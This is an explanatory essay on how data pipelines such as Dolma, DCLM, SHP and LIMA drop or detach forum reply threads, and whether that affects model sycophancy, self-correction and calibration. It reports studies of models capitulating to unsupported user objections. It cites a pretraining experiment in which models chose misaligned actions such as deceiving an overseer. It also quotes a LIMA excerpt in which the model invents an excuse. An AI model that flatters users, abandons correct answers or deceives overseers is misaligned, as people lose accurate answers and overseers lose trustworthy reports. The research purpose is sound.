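# What language models lose about disagreement and self-correction when reply threads are filtered out of training data

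## Reply threads, training data and the behaviours in question

A large language model learns to write by predicting text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, over trillions of tokens. Much of that text comes from the web, including discussion sites such as Reddit. Developers usually filter and reformat these discussions with software before training, which removes many replies or separates them from the messages they answered. Replies are where people object to one another, bring evidence and occasionally admit to being wrong. Chatbots often drop a correct answer as soon as a user objects to it. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether the missing replies contribute to this behaviour. Such a test would train two models on matched text, one with reply threads and one without, and compare how they handle disagreement. Without it, the evidence has to come from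 related experiments.

An invented example illustrates the terms. On a cooking forum, Ana posts that pasta cooks faster in the mountains because water boils sooner there. Ben replies that this doesn't sound right. Ana stands by her claim, saying that water does boil at a lower temperature at altitude and that anyone can look it up. Ben agrees about the boiling point but points out that at 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C and gets no hotter, so the pasta takes longer. Ana replies that she had it backwards. Carla replies separately to the original post, saying that she always packs pasta for hiking trips.

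A thread is a post and all the replies under it, arranged as a tree. Ben's first message and Carla's are root replies because they answer Ana's post directly. The other three messages, at depths two, three and four, are nested replies because each answers another reply. Pushback is any message that objects to what the previous speaker said. Ben's first pushback is a bare objection, with neither a reason nor an alternative answer, while his second gives evidence. A concession grants that the other side is right, either on one point (Ben, on the boiling temperature) or on the whole question (Ana, at the end).

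The thread is interesting as training data because Ana keeps her view when Ben merely doubts it and gives it up when he explains why. A filter that removes everything below the root replies leaves only a false claim, an unexplained doubt and a remark about hiking.

### How the training stages use text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe the task as predicting what comes next from the opening stretch of a document, which may be a book, a piece of code or a conversation on a web forum. For a document with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so as to lower

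$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

a sum that grows whenever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually followed. A model that has been through this stage only is a base model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues training on example prompts paired with the responses the model should give. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of them marked better, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. Developers can assign that mark without judging the two texts. For part of the preference data behind Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, they marked the answer from a 32-billion-parameter model as better and the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as worse (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*,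 2026). That preference set holds about 260,000 pairs, far less text than pretraining, for which *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

Three stages is a simplification. Olmo 3 has a midtraining stage of 100 billion carefully chosen tokens after pretraining, and it ends with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check. The order can vary too. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, including a flagship that goes through reinforcement learning before a last round of SFT. The project used preference pairs only for two of the smaller models, to stop them from falling into repetitive loops. About 10 trillion of its pretraining tokens are synthetic (written by other models), so human discussion makes up a smaller share of the data than it would in a corpus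 of web pages alone.

Predicting tokens could teach a model a habit such as conceding. Suppose Ana's thread is a single document in the corpus. When the model is trained on her last message, its loss is lower if it gives a high probability to an admission of error after an explanation like Ben's. Over very many threads, the most efficient way to lower the loss is to encode something general about when people give in and when they don't. Marks and colleagues argue that to predict how a forum discussion continues, a model has to simulate the participants as characters, including their dispositions. Post-training (everything after the base model) then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete this account is.

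There is some evidence for this from model internals. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that activation directions corresponding to character traits form very early in pretraining, and that directions taken from a base checkpoint still steer the post-trained versions of the same model. Which parts of the pretraining data produce those directions is still an open question, so we don't know whether reply threads contribute to them.

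### Four behaviours that can come apart

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, study factual sycophancy, which they define as a shift from the answer the model would otherwise give towards a user's mistaken and unsupported belief. The form that matters most here is capitulation, in which the model withdraws a correct answer because the user objects.

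Warranted disagreement is telling the user that a claim is wrong, or standing by an answer, when the evidence supports doing so. Shapira and colleagues count a change of answer as warranted if the support available at the time justified it, whether or not the new answer turns out to be correct. By that standard, Ana did nothing wrong by ignoring Ben's first message, even though Ben was right.

Self-correction is noticing and repairing an error in one's own output without being told of it. It is easy to confuse with accepting a correction, and Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two with a neat device. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply (that 1 + 1 is 3, say) and let the model carry on. The measure is

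$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's own reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})},$$

so zero means that the model recovers equally well in both cases, and one means that it never recovers from an error of its own. Over 14 open models the average was 64.5%. Those models often had the knowledge to fix the error and fixed it only when it seemed to be somebody else's.

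Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) defines a model as calibrated if the answers to which it assigns confidence $p$ are correct with probability $p$. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is calculated by sorting answers into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A perfect score is zero. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports an error of 0.017 for one 12-billion-parameter model before post-training and 0.264 after it. A low error can be misleading, because a model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer scores perfectly, even though its confidence scores can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

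These four behaviours don't rise and fall together. A model that never changes its answer will never capitulate, but nobody can correct it either. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two scores. The first is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons when the user presses without evidence, and the second is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when given a relevant reference note. A good model scores low on the first and high on the second. When Ma and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to resist pressure, its yielding on a fact-checking dataset fell by 32.9 percentage points, but its updating on evidence also fell, by roughly 50 points.

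Other work supports this. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a test of models fine-tuned against sycophancy. When a simulated user tentatively offered the right answer to questions the models had answered wrongly, they accepted it only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time. Recent commercial models show the same pattern. Shapira and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 therefore has a much better sycophancy score, but it also adopted the suggestion just 27% of the time when it came from a source described as reliable, against 98% for Sonnet 5.

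Part of this entanglement may come from how researchers test models. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) concludes that sycophancy and self-correction behave like a single tendency to change the answer when a model has no room to finish its reasoning, but like two distinct tendencies when it does, with self-correction the larger effect. (The paper defines self-correction more broadly than Tsui does, including repairs that follow pushback.) In either case, a count of changed answers is hard to interpret without knowing what prompted the changes. A model trained without reply threads might therefore be missing something more specific than disagreement. The useful examples would be ones like Ana's, where the reaction depends on the quality of the objection.

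### Two kinds of loss, and a chain of four links

A data pipeline can delete a nested reply because it is too short, has too few votes or sits too deep in the tree. It can also keep the reply but detach it from the message it answers, for instance by storing every comment as a separate document. The Reddit pipeline for Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, does both. It drops comments shorter than 500 characters or with fewer than three votes and turns the rest into independent documents (*Dolma*, 2024).

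The two losses have different effects on the training objective. Deletion removes the reply's tokens from the sum, so the model never practises predicting them. Detachment leaves the tokens in and changes what the model predicts them from. With the thread intact, Ana's last message contributes

$$\log p_\theta(\text{admission} \mid \text{claim},\ \text{doubt},\ \text{defence},\ \text{evidence}),$$

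and with the message on its own only $\log p_\theta(\text{admission})$. The model can still learn the wording of an admission and roughly how common admissions are. It can't learn from this example what sort of argument brings one about. Some detached replies will fare better than Ana's, since people often quote or restate the claim they are attacking. Nor is detachment forced on anyone. The developers behind *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) trained their model to generate each Reddit comment from the full thread leading up to it.

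The hypothesis that lost replies damage the four behaviours is a chain of claims, and it needs all of them:

1. Data pipelines lose nested replies, by deletion or by detachment.
2. The lost replies held a large share of the examples of people objecting, defending a position and conceding.
3. Models learn how to disagree and how to give way from such examples.
4. Later training does not make up for the loss.

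Each case in the following sections tests one link. The first two links are questions about text that can be settled by reading code and counting comments. The third is harder, partly because the direction of the effect is unclear. Forums also contain people who give in at the first sign of hostility and people who never concede anything, so a model that learned from all of them might become more sycophantic, or just more stubborn. For the fourth, researchers disagree even about the stage of training at which the problem starts. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found capitulation to a bare objection largely absent from base models. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) found yielding before post-training in most of the 30 model lineages they followed.

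The closest precedent for the third and fourth links concerns text about AI systems rather than reply threads. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI systems in their training data. They then gave the models scenarios with one acceptable and one misaligned action, such as deceiving an overseer. The baseline model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Replacing about 9% of the pretraining documents to filter out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, at about 1% of the tokens, lowered it to 9%. All the models then went through identical SFT and preference optimization. When the system prompt included a request for good behaviour, the baseline ended at 34% and the model with the added documents at 9%.

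So removing text from pretraining can change a behaviour, adding a small amount of text can change it more, and the difference can persist through later training. This gives the hypothesis some support. But Tice and colleagues wrote their documents around the scenarios they tested (though the effect did carry over to questions without matching documents), whereas a forum thread about pasta has no such connection to a chatbot's conversation with a user. Also, their model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI was less misaligned than the baseline after post-training. If reply threads worked the same way, even a clear effect on the base model would leave it uncertain which way the finished assistant would move.

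## How pretraining corpora lose nested replies: Dolma's Reddit data and forum pages

Commercial developers seldom reveal how they prepare their training data, so outsiders can look for missing replies only in open corpora. Dolma's Reddit data is a good place to start because *Dolma* describes the filtering rules, the reasons for them and an experiment on how to format threads. The corpus dates from 2024, and its developers at the Allen Institute for AI have since replaced it, so it shows past practice.

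Dolma's Reddit portion holds 377 million documents and 89 billion tokens, about 3% of the corpus. The developers say they derived it from 378 million posts written between December 2005 and March 2023. Each message became its own document, and the filters must have removed far more than the one million messages that separate the two figures, so 378 million is probably the count after filtering. If so, the share of comments that the filters removed is unknown.

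### Three ways to flatten a thread

A thread branches, but training text has to be one sequence of tokens, so the developers tried three ways of flattening threads. These would treat Ana's pasta thread as follows.

- Separate documents: each post and each comment stands alone, so the thread becomes six unrelated texts.
- Partial threads: comments from the same thread form a dialogue, up to a maximum depth, but the original post stays separate. Ben's doubt, Ana's defence, Ben's explanation and Ana's admission could all stay together, while the claim they are arguing about would sit in another document.
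- Full threads: the post and every comment under it form one document, with indentation (as in computer code) to mark the depth of each comment.

Only a full thread lets a model predict Ana's admission from everything that led up to it.

The developers trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model for each format on up to 150 billion tokens. The model trained on separate documents scored best, and the developers adopted that format for Dolma. They suspected that the artificial formatting of the combined versions had hurt training, but left the question to future work. In an appendix, they offer a slightly different guess, that the formatting brought in unhelpful material such as short and repeated comments. If the combined versions contained short comments that the separate version lacked, the experiment changed both which messages were included and how they were linked, so nobody can tell which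 change lowered the scores.

Another possible cause is the models' short context window, which held only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. Busy Reddit threads run much longer than that, so a model trained on full threads would often have received a reply without the message it answered, and with indentation that no longer meant much. Models with longer context windows might benefit more from the same format, and the developers list their use of a single small model as a limitation.

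The bigger problem is what they measured. The benchmark suite consisted of:

- ARC (in an easy and a harder version), SciQ and OpenBookQA, which ask science questions;
- BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage;
- PIQA, which tests physical common sense;
- HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday situation;
- WinoGrande, where it works out what a pronoun refers to.

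In all of these evaluations, the model ranks ready-made answers to a single question. Nobody objects to its choice, and it has no chance to revise it. A model that drops every answer at the first objection could therefore score the same as one that weighs objections properly.

The developers also tracked how well their models predicted various kinds of text, including posts from 4chan and the social network Gab. This test is a little more relevant, since a model that understands arguments should predict forum text better. But the test's Reddit samples came from Dolma's own Reddit data, which consists of isolated messages, so they measure how well a model predicts isolated messages.

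The developers note that nobody can fully measure the benefit of code in pretraining until a model can write working programs, which usually takes fine-tuning. The benefit of threads may also be hard to measure before fine-tuning, because a base model does not consistently act as the assistant whose answer a user is challenging. The experiment therefore supports storing comments separately to improve scores on science and common-sense questions, but it provides no evidence about the effect on sycophancy or self-correction.

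According to Dolma's survey of earlier corpora, Meta instead kept only the longest chain of comments in each Reddit thread when it prepared the training data for OPT, a family of models it released in 2022. This cut the Reddit data by 66%. In Ana's thread, the same rule would drop Carla's remark about hiking and keep the whole argument in order. So a pipeline can discard two thirds of its text and still preserve an exchange like this one, but storing every message separately loses the exchange even if no text is deleted.

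### Ana's thread under Dolma's filters

Dolma did delete words, though. The pipeline removed comments with fewer than 500 characters or fewer than three votes, and original posts with fewer than 400 characters (the paper's datasheet gives 500). The vote count is upvotes minus downvotes. A new Reddit comment starts with one upvote from its own author, so to reach three it needs at least two more upvotes than downvotes from other readers. Here is the thread again, with made-up lengths and votes.

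| Message | Depth | Characters | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana claims that pasta cooks faster in the mountains | 0 | 620 | 40 | Kept |
| Ben says this doesn't sound right | 1 | 45 | 12 | Removed: too short |
| Ana defends her claim | 2 | 210 | 5 | Removed: too short |
| Ben explains why the pasta takes longer | 3 | 640 | 2 | Removed: too few votes |
| Ana admits she had it backwards | 4 | 60 | 2 | Removed: too short, too few votes |
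| Carla describes the pasta she packs for hikes | 1 | 540 | 9 | Kept |

All that remains is a false claim about pasta and a remark about hiking, in two separate documents.

With one more vote, Ben's explanation would be kept as a document, but without the comment it corrects. Admissions like Ana's and bare objections are short because there is little more to say. The 500-character minimum, about 85 words, removes them regardless of their depth or votes. A long argument can pass, so the filter favours people who are making a case over people who are reacting to one.

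The vote rule works against nested replies more directly. The developers justify it partly because comments "deeply nested in a conversational thread" are more likely to have low scores, and partly because low-scoring content is more likely to lead to emotionally charged discussion. They treated depth as a sign of low quality, so the loss of nested replies was not accidental. That choice is defensible if the goal is informative prose, since long exchanges on Reddit often degenerate.

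The next step filters out toxic text. The developers trained two small classifiers, one for hateful or abusive language and one for obscene content, on forum comments that people had labelled as toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting and so on. When they tested two cut-off scores on web pages, the mild one (0.4) removed 5.5–7.3% of the text and the strict one (0.0004) removed 29.1–34.9%. The strict cut-off generally led to better benchmark scores, but the developers chose the mild one because they needed enough text to reach their target size. They planned to be stricter in future versions.

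These percentages are for web pages, and the figures for Reddit could be quite different. The developers used the mild cut-off for Reddit too, and according to the datasheet, the filter removes individual sentences rather than whole comments. If Ben had opened his explanation with an insult, the filter would probably have cut the insult and kept the physics. This might be useful, since a model would see reasons without abuse. The strict cut-off is more worrying because it removes a third of ordinary web text. The classifier must be flagging many harmless sentences, and some of those are likely to be plain disagreement. No test of this is available for Dolma, so it's only a suspicion.

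The developers also excluded deleted and adult posts, and everything from a list of 26,123 banned or adult communities. A researcher could regroup the surviving comments by thread, because Dolma's metadata includes a thread identifier for each Reddit document. Recovering the missing comments would require the original archive from Pushshift, a project that collected Reddit data for researchers. Pushshift stopped distributing the archive after Reddit changed its terms, though unofficial copies still circulate.

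### Forum pages on the open web

Discussions also reach training data as ordinary web pages. Most of Dolma, and most of the corpora that came after it, consists of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that includes many forums. Here threads can be lost without anyone deciding to split them up, when software converts a page from HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display, into plain text. The software has to find the main content and discard menus, adverts and footers. Many of these tools work best on articles, and on an article page, an HTML block labelled "comment" usually isn't part of the article.

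An early report of this problem came from a blogger who searched a public sample of a GPT-2-style corpus for online discussions. The sample included plenty of discussion pages, but the developers had used a tool made for cleaning newspaper text, which tries to find a page's main content and kept only a single post from each discussion. The blogger reproduced the result with the tool, and later concluded that GPT-3's training data also had the problem to some extent. A reader replied that it couldn't be too bad, having seen GPT-3 write plausible discussions among several people, complete with usernames and dates. Both could be right if the tool failed on some forums and worked on others.

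Dolma's web text comes from the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, which includes nearly everything on the page. A forum thread would be included whole, but with a username, a date and a "reply" button around every message. One of Dolma's quality rules then removes documents in which more than half of the lines don't end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark. A page full of usernames and buttons could easily fail that test, and the entire thread would then be removed.

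Most developers have since switched to dedicated extraction tools. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token web corpus from Hugging Face, uses Trafilatura, and that DCLM, another large web corpus, uses Resiliparse. Models trained on text from either tool perform better than models trained on Common Crawl's own text. Ma, Qiu and colleagues built a third tool, MinerU-HTML, which uses a small language model to label each block of a page as main content or not. Two sets of test pages now give separate scores for discussions, with 1 being perfect. Theirs has 7,887 pages in total, most drawn at random from Common Crawl. The other, from *WCXB* (Foley, 2026), has a development set that includes 113 forum pages from systems such as phpBB, Discourse and vBulletin.

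| Tool | Ma, Qiu and colleagues: forums and Q&A pages | Foley: forum pages | Foley: articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Trafilatura | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| MinerU-HTML | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

All three tools do worse on discussions than on articles, and Trafilatura's drop is the largest. Foley's explanation is that tools lose the main content of a forum thread when they treat comment-related HTML labels as clutter. Foley also built one of the competing tools and tuned it on these pages, but that doesn't obviously affect the comparison among the three tools in the table.

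### What a low extraction score means

It would be wrong to read a score of 0.58 as "42% of the replies are missing". The score is an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the extracted text that belongs to the main content) with recall $R$ (the share of the main content that the tool extracted):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose Ana's thread appears on a web forum, again with 2,115 characters in total. A tool that extracts only Ben's 640-character explanation has perfect precision and a recall of 0.30, which gives an F1 of 0.46. A tool that extracts the whole thread plus about 4,900 characters of menus and adverts has perfect recall and a precision of 0.30, so its F1 is also 0.46. The two tools get the same score even though only the second keeps the argument intact.

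Telling these cases apart requires separate figures for precision and recall, which Foley gives for all page types together. Trafilatura has a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.79, while Resiliparse has 0.78 and 0.86, so Trafilatura tends to leave things out and Resiliparse tends to let clutter in. Foley also listed short phrases that a correct extraction must contain and others that it must not, and the results fit this pattern. Resiliparse captured 74.5% of the required phrases and 22.8% of the forbidden ones, against 69.5% and 6.6% for Trafilatura. If the pattern holds on forum pages, a good part of Trafilatura's low score there reflects missing posts. For a single page with perfect precision, an F1 of 0.575 would mean that only 40% of the text had survived. But the published score is an average over pages, so it could also come from some threads surviving almost whole and others disappearing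 almost completely.

Resiliparse scores 0.53 in one source and 0.76 in the other, but the two scores measure different things. Ma, Qiu and colleagues count matching five-word sequences, while Foley counts matching words in any order. The pages also differ, since Foley's are mostly in English and the category used by Ma, Qiu and colleagues includes question-and-answer sites. Neither difference obviously explains why Trafilatura scores the same in both sources. Overall, Resiliparse's losses on forums seem to be between moderate and severe, and Trafilatura's are probably severe.

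A high score also doesn't guarantee that a thread is still usable. Foley's measure ignores word order, so a tool that shuffled the posts would get the same score. The reference texts contain no formatting, so the measure also ignores indentation that shows who answered whom. Losing that indentation may be harmless on forums that list posts chronologically, because a reader can usually tell from the wording which message a reply addresses. On sites with branching threads, a flat list can put Carla's remark about hiking between Ben's explanation and Ana's admission, which makes it harder for the model to work out what Ana is conceding.

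### What quality classifiers prefer

Pages that survive extraction then go through a quality filter. The most influential is DCLM's, which scores each page with fastText, a simple and very fast method that classifies a document by its words and pairs of words, and keeps only the top 10%. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the classifier learned to distinguish random web pages from good examples. Those examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses, and from Reddit's ExplainLikeImFive community, where people ask for simple explanations.

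DCLM's developers chose Reddit threads with at least three comments, then kept only the question and the highest-scoring answer. This removed every objection, follow-up and correction before the classifier was trained, so it learned to classify text as good based on examples of a question followed by one successful answer.

DCLM's fastText filter doesn't necessarily reject arguments, because it scores the words on a page without identifying replies. A forum page with a clear explanation near the top probably contains many of the words that raise its score, and if the page passes, the dispute further down is kept too. The filter could therefore increase the share of forum pages. But there is evidence that it penalises good text in an unfamiliar format. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier trained on the same kinds of data and found well-formed, informative texts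 to which it gave a 0% chance of being high quality. The suggested explanation is that the classifier had learned to associate low quality with news articles and other text that isn't in question-and-answer form. A page on which two people argue about a news story isn't in that form either. It would be easy to run the classifier on a few thousand such pages, but there don't seem to be any published results.

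Other developers have adopted the same preference. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a corpus filtered with DCLM's classifier and a second one trained partly on pages that a language model had rated as educational. For Dolma 3, the successor to Dolma, Ettinger and colleagues trained a new version of DCLM's classifier on its original two datasets plus UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations. These conversations do have several turns, but a chatbot always gives the answers, so they may carry over whatever habits that chatbot had when users objected.

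### Reddit, forums and Stack Exchange in newer corpora

Dolma 3 has no Reddit portion in its pretraining data. Web pages make up 76% of the mix, scientific PDFs 14% and code 7%, and the rest is mathematics, LaTeX papers and Wikipedia. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, isn't a separate source either. Human discussions can therefore enter only as web pages that pass through Resiliparse and the quality classifier. Ettinger and colleagues sorted these pages by topic and quality but not by format, so their procedure doesn't directly set the share of forum threads. They chose the balance of topics by training many tiny models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would do best on a set of benchmark tasks.

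Reddit reappears in the midtraining stage, where a synthetic dataset called Reddit To Flashcards supplies 5.9% of the tokens. Judging by its name, the dataset appears to contain study cards rather than conversations. Choices like this also affect models built by other organisations. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes using Dolma 3's midtraining mix to train Instella-MoE.

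The institute's previous model family, OLMo 2, did include Stack Exchange in midtraining, but in a form that removed most of the debate. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the developers rearranged the site's content into question-answer pairs and kept only those with an accepted answer, at least three votes for the question and at least five for the answer. People on Stack Exchange who think an answer is wrong often say so in a comment beneath it, and a question-answer pair has no obvious place for those comments. The pairs also leave out the rejected answers, which might have shown what a plausible mistake looks like.

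The clearest exception is the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Common Pile v0.1* that online discussions can help models follow the structure of a conversation. They therefore put each Stack Exchange question in one document with its answers and the comments on both, in the order they appear on the site. The collection also includes GitHub comments, where programmers discuss bugs and proposed changes, chat logs from the Ubuntu software community going back to 2004, and debates in the British House of Commons since 1918. It has no Reddit portion, and the developers left out a Hacker News dataset because they couldn't be sure of its licence.

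The first link of the hypothesis, that pipelines lose nested replies, therefore holds for some corpora but not others. It holds for Dolma's Reddit data by design. It very probably holds for forum pages in FineWeb, since Trafilatura did poorly in both measurements. The evidence is weaker for Dolma 3, because the two measurements of Resiliparse disagree and nobody has published a count of threads before and after filtering. The Common Pile keeps comments, which shows that losing them is a choice. Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it that performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size trained with similar amounts of compute, so keeping the comments evidently didn't ruin the models.

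### The experiments that come closest

No direct test appears to exist of whether filtering out reply threads changes how models handle disagreement and self-correction, but some published work comes close. Dolma's comparison of formats varied how Reddit threads were presented, but its tests didn't measure these behaviours. Anyone could test how the Common Pile models respond to pushback, but they differ from other models in nearly all of their training data, so a difference in behaviour would be weak evidence about the effect of threads.

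Ma, Qiu and colleagues extracted text from the same two Common Crawl snapshots with both Trafilatura and MinerU-HTML, then applied identical filters to the results. The MinerU-HTML version had 372 billion tokens, compared with 317 billion for Trafilatura. They trained two matched 1.5-billion-parameter models, each on 62 billion tokens from one version. The experiment is promising because MinerU-HTML is much better at extracting discussions, so the two models' training data probably differed in how many complete threads it contained.

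The model trained on MinerU-HTML text averaged 50.8% accuracy over 13 benchmarks, and the model trained on Trafilatura text averaged 49.7%. The 13 include every benchmark in Dolma's suite. One of the additions, CoQA, uses conversations, but they consist of questions about a passage, and nobody disputes an answer. Even with better tests, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because MinerU-HTML also preserves far more code, formulas and tables. The code it extracted had a similarity of 0.91 to the original, compared with 0.13 for Trafilatura. A cleaner experiment would use MinerU-HTML for all pages and delete the replies from the training data in half of the runs.

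Benchmarks in which a model answers once and nobody replies have shaped nearly all the decisions described here. Separate comments, strict toxicity filtering, dedicated extraction tools and a preference for question-and-answer text all improved scores on these benchmarks. If any of these choices made models worse at handling a reply, the benchmarks would not have detected it.

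## What fine-tuning data keeps of conversations: top answers, chat logs and preference pairs

Fine-tuning could make up for some of what pretraining loses. Its datasets are small enough for developers to choose or write every example, so a few thousand good arguments would be a noticeable share of the total. Several well-known fine-tuning sets also come from human discussions, but their developers mostly wanted good answers, and picking the best answer to a question tends to remove the argument around it.

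### Stanford Human Preferences

Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), from 2023, contains 385,563 preference pairs from 18 Reddit communities. According to the dataset card, each example is a post with two top-level comments, so nothing from further down the thread is included. The comment with the higher score counts as better. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so the developers used a pair only when the later comment had the higher score.

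Ana's pasta thread has two top-level replies, Ben's doubt with 12 votes and Carla's remark about hiking with 9. The thread yields a preference pair only if Carla replied first, because otherwise Ben's reply might have more votes just because it was posted earlier. That pair ranks Ben's unexplained doubt above Carla's remark. Whoever replied first, the preference data leaves out Ana's defence, Ben's explanation and Ana's admission.

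Two other rules make concessions rarer. The developers excluded comments by the post's author and posts that the author had edited, the latter presumably because the comments might no longer match the text. Reddit users often admit a mistake by adding a note to their post, so edited posts were one of the few places where a concession could have survived.

SHP does contain plenty of disagreement. About 11% of the pairs come from ChangeMyView, a community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A model trained on those pairs can learn which opening argument readers vote for, but not whether the argument persuaded the person who posted the opinion or what that person said in reply. According to the dataset card, the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one.

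### LIMA's filter and its thirty dialogues

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 examples to test how well a small, carefully chosen set would work. They took 400 of the examples from Stack Exchange, using the top answer to each question if its score was at least 10. An automatic filter then removed answers that were too short (under 1,200 characters) or too long, answers in the first person ("I", "my"), and answers that referred to other answers ("as mentioned").

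The rules suit their aim, which was to match the style of a helpful assistant. But it is hard to admit a mistake without writing "I" or to object to an answer without mentioning it, so the filter removes much of the language of disagreement even from answers that stand on their own.

Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, with and without the quality and style filters, and asked ChatGPT to grade the models' responses for helpfulness. The model trained on filtered answers scored about half a point higher on a six-point scale. Because the filters selected answers by length, votes and style at once, the experiment doesn't show whether removing first-person answers helped. The experiment also tested single responses, as do the benchmarks behind most pretraining decisions.

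With no conversations in its training data, LIMA failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges in 6 out of 10 test conversations. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the model with 30 added dialogues, 10 they wrote themselves and 20 they adapted from comment chains on Stack Exchange. In 10 more conversations with the same prompts, the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 responses to 1 in 46.

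This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to make up for the lost threads with little effort. But the ratings were for general quality, and nobody tested whether the model gave in to bad objections. In one published excerpt, the model suggests a title about alien visitors for its story, and the user objects that the story has nothing to do with aliens. The model replies that the user is right, but then defends itself with a made-up explanation that the story was a play on the idea of aliens in Egypt.

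Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model learns almost all of its abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, thirty dialogues might bring out a skill at arguing that the model had already learned from threads, but they couldn't create one. The result makes the contents of the pretraining data more important, even though the repair took only thirty dialogues.

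### OpenAssistant's conversation trees

OpenAssistant is the closest of the three datasets in shape to a forum thread. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 161,443 messages arranged in trees. More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to it, playing both the user (called the prompter) and the assistant. Of the 66,497 trees, 10,968 are complete, with about eight messages each. Most of the others contain only an opening prompt.

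Below the opening prompt, assistant and prompter messages alternate. Under the published settings, a tree can grow to a depth of five, and each assistant message should get one prompter reply. Prompters were advised to ask for clarification, modify the request, ask a follow-up question or change direction. The list doesn't include telling the assistant that it is wrong, though no rule forbids it. There doesn't seem to be a published count of how often prompters did so.

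Under the guidelines, volunteers playing the assistant had to stay polite even with rude users, present only verified information and ask for clarification when a request was unclear. The guidelines didn't cover when to stand by an answer or how to admit an error. One rule does relate to calibration, since volunteers ranking replies had to place an admission of not knowing above a wrong answer and below a correct one.

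The way Kilcher and colleagues collected the messages also affects what an argument in this dataset would look like. Volunteers added one message at a time to trees that others had started, so the person answering an objection often hadn't written the disputed answer. Ana defends her claim because she made it, but a volunteer has less reason to defend someone else's and may find it easier to write a better answer.

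Moderation may have removed some corrections too. When moderators deleted a message, they also removed everything below it, and Kilcher and colleagues mention factual inaccuracy as a possible reason for deletion. So if the assistant said something false and the prompter corrected it, deleting the false answer would also delete the correction. Few messages were deleted (3,422 in a sample of 74,781), but any corrections lost this way would come from conversations that contained a mistake.

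### How often users object in chat logs

Developers can also train on records of real people talking to chatbots. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues collected a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to keep the transcripts. The chatbot was mostly GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4, and the conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). A larger release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) stops its analysis before September 2024 because of large spikes in later traffic. The other big collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), comes from a website where people try out different models.

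Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They excluded offensive and non-English conversations, which left 223. In 77 of these, the user reacted explicitly to the model's previous answer. These 77 conversations contained 101 such reactions, which they sorted as follows.

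| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Objects and gives a correction | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Objects without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
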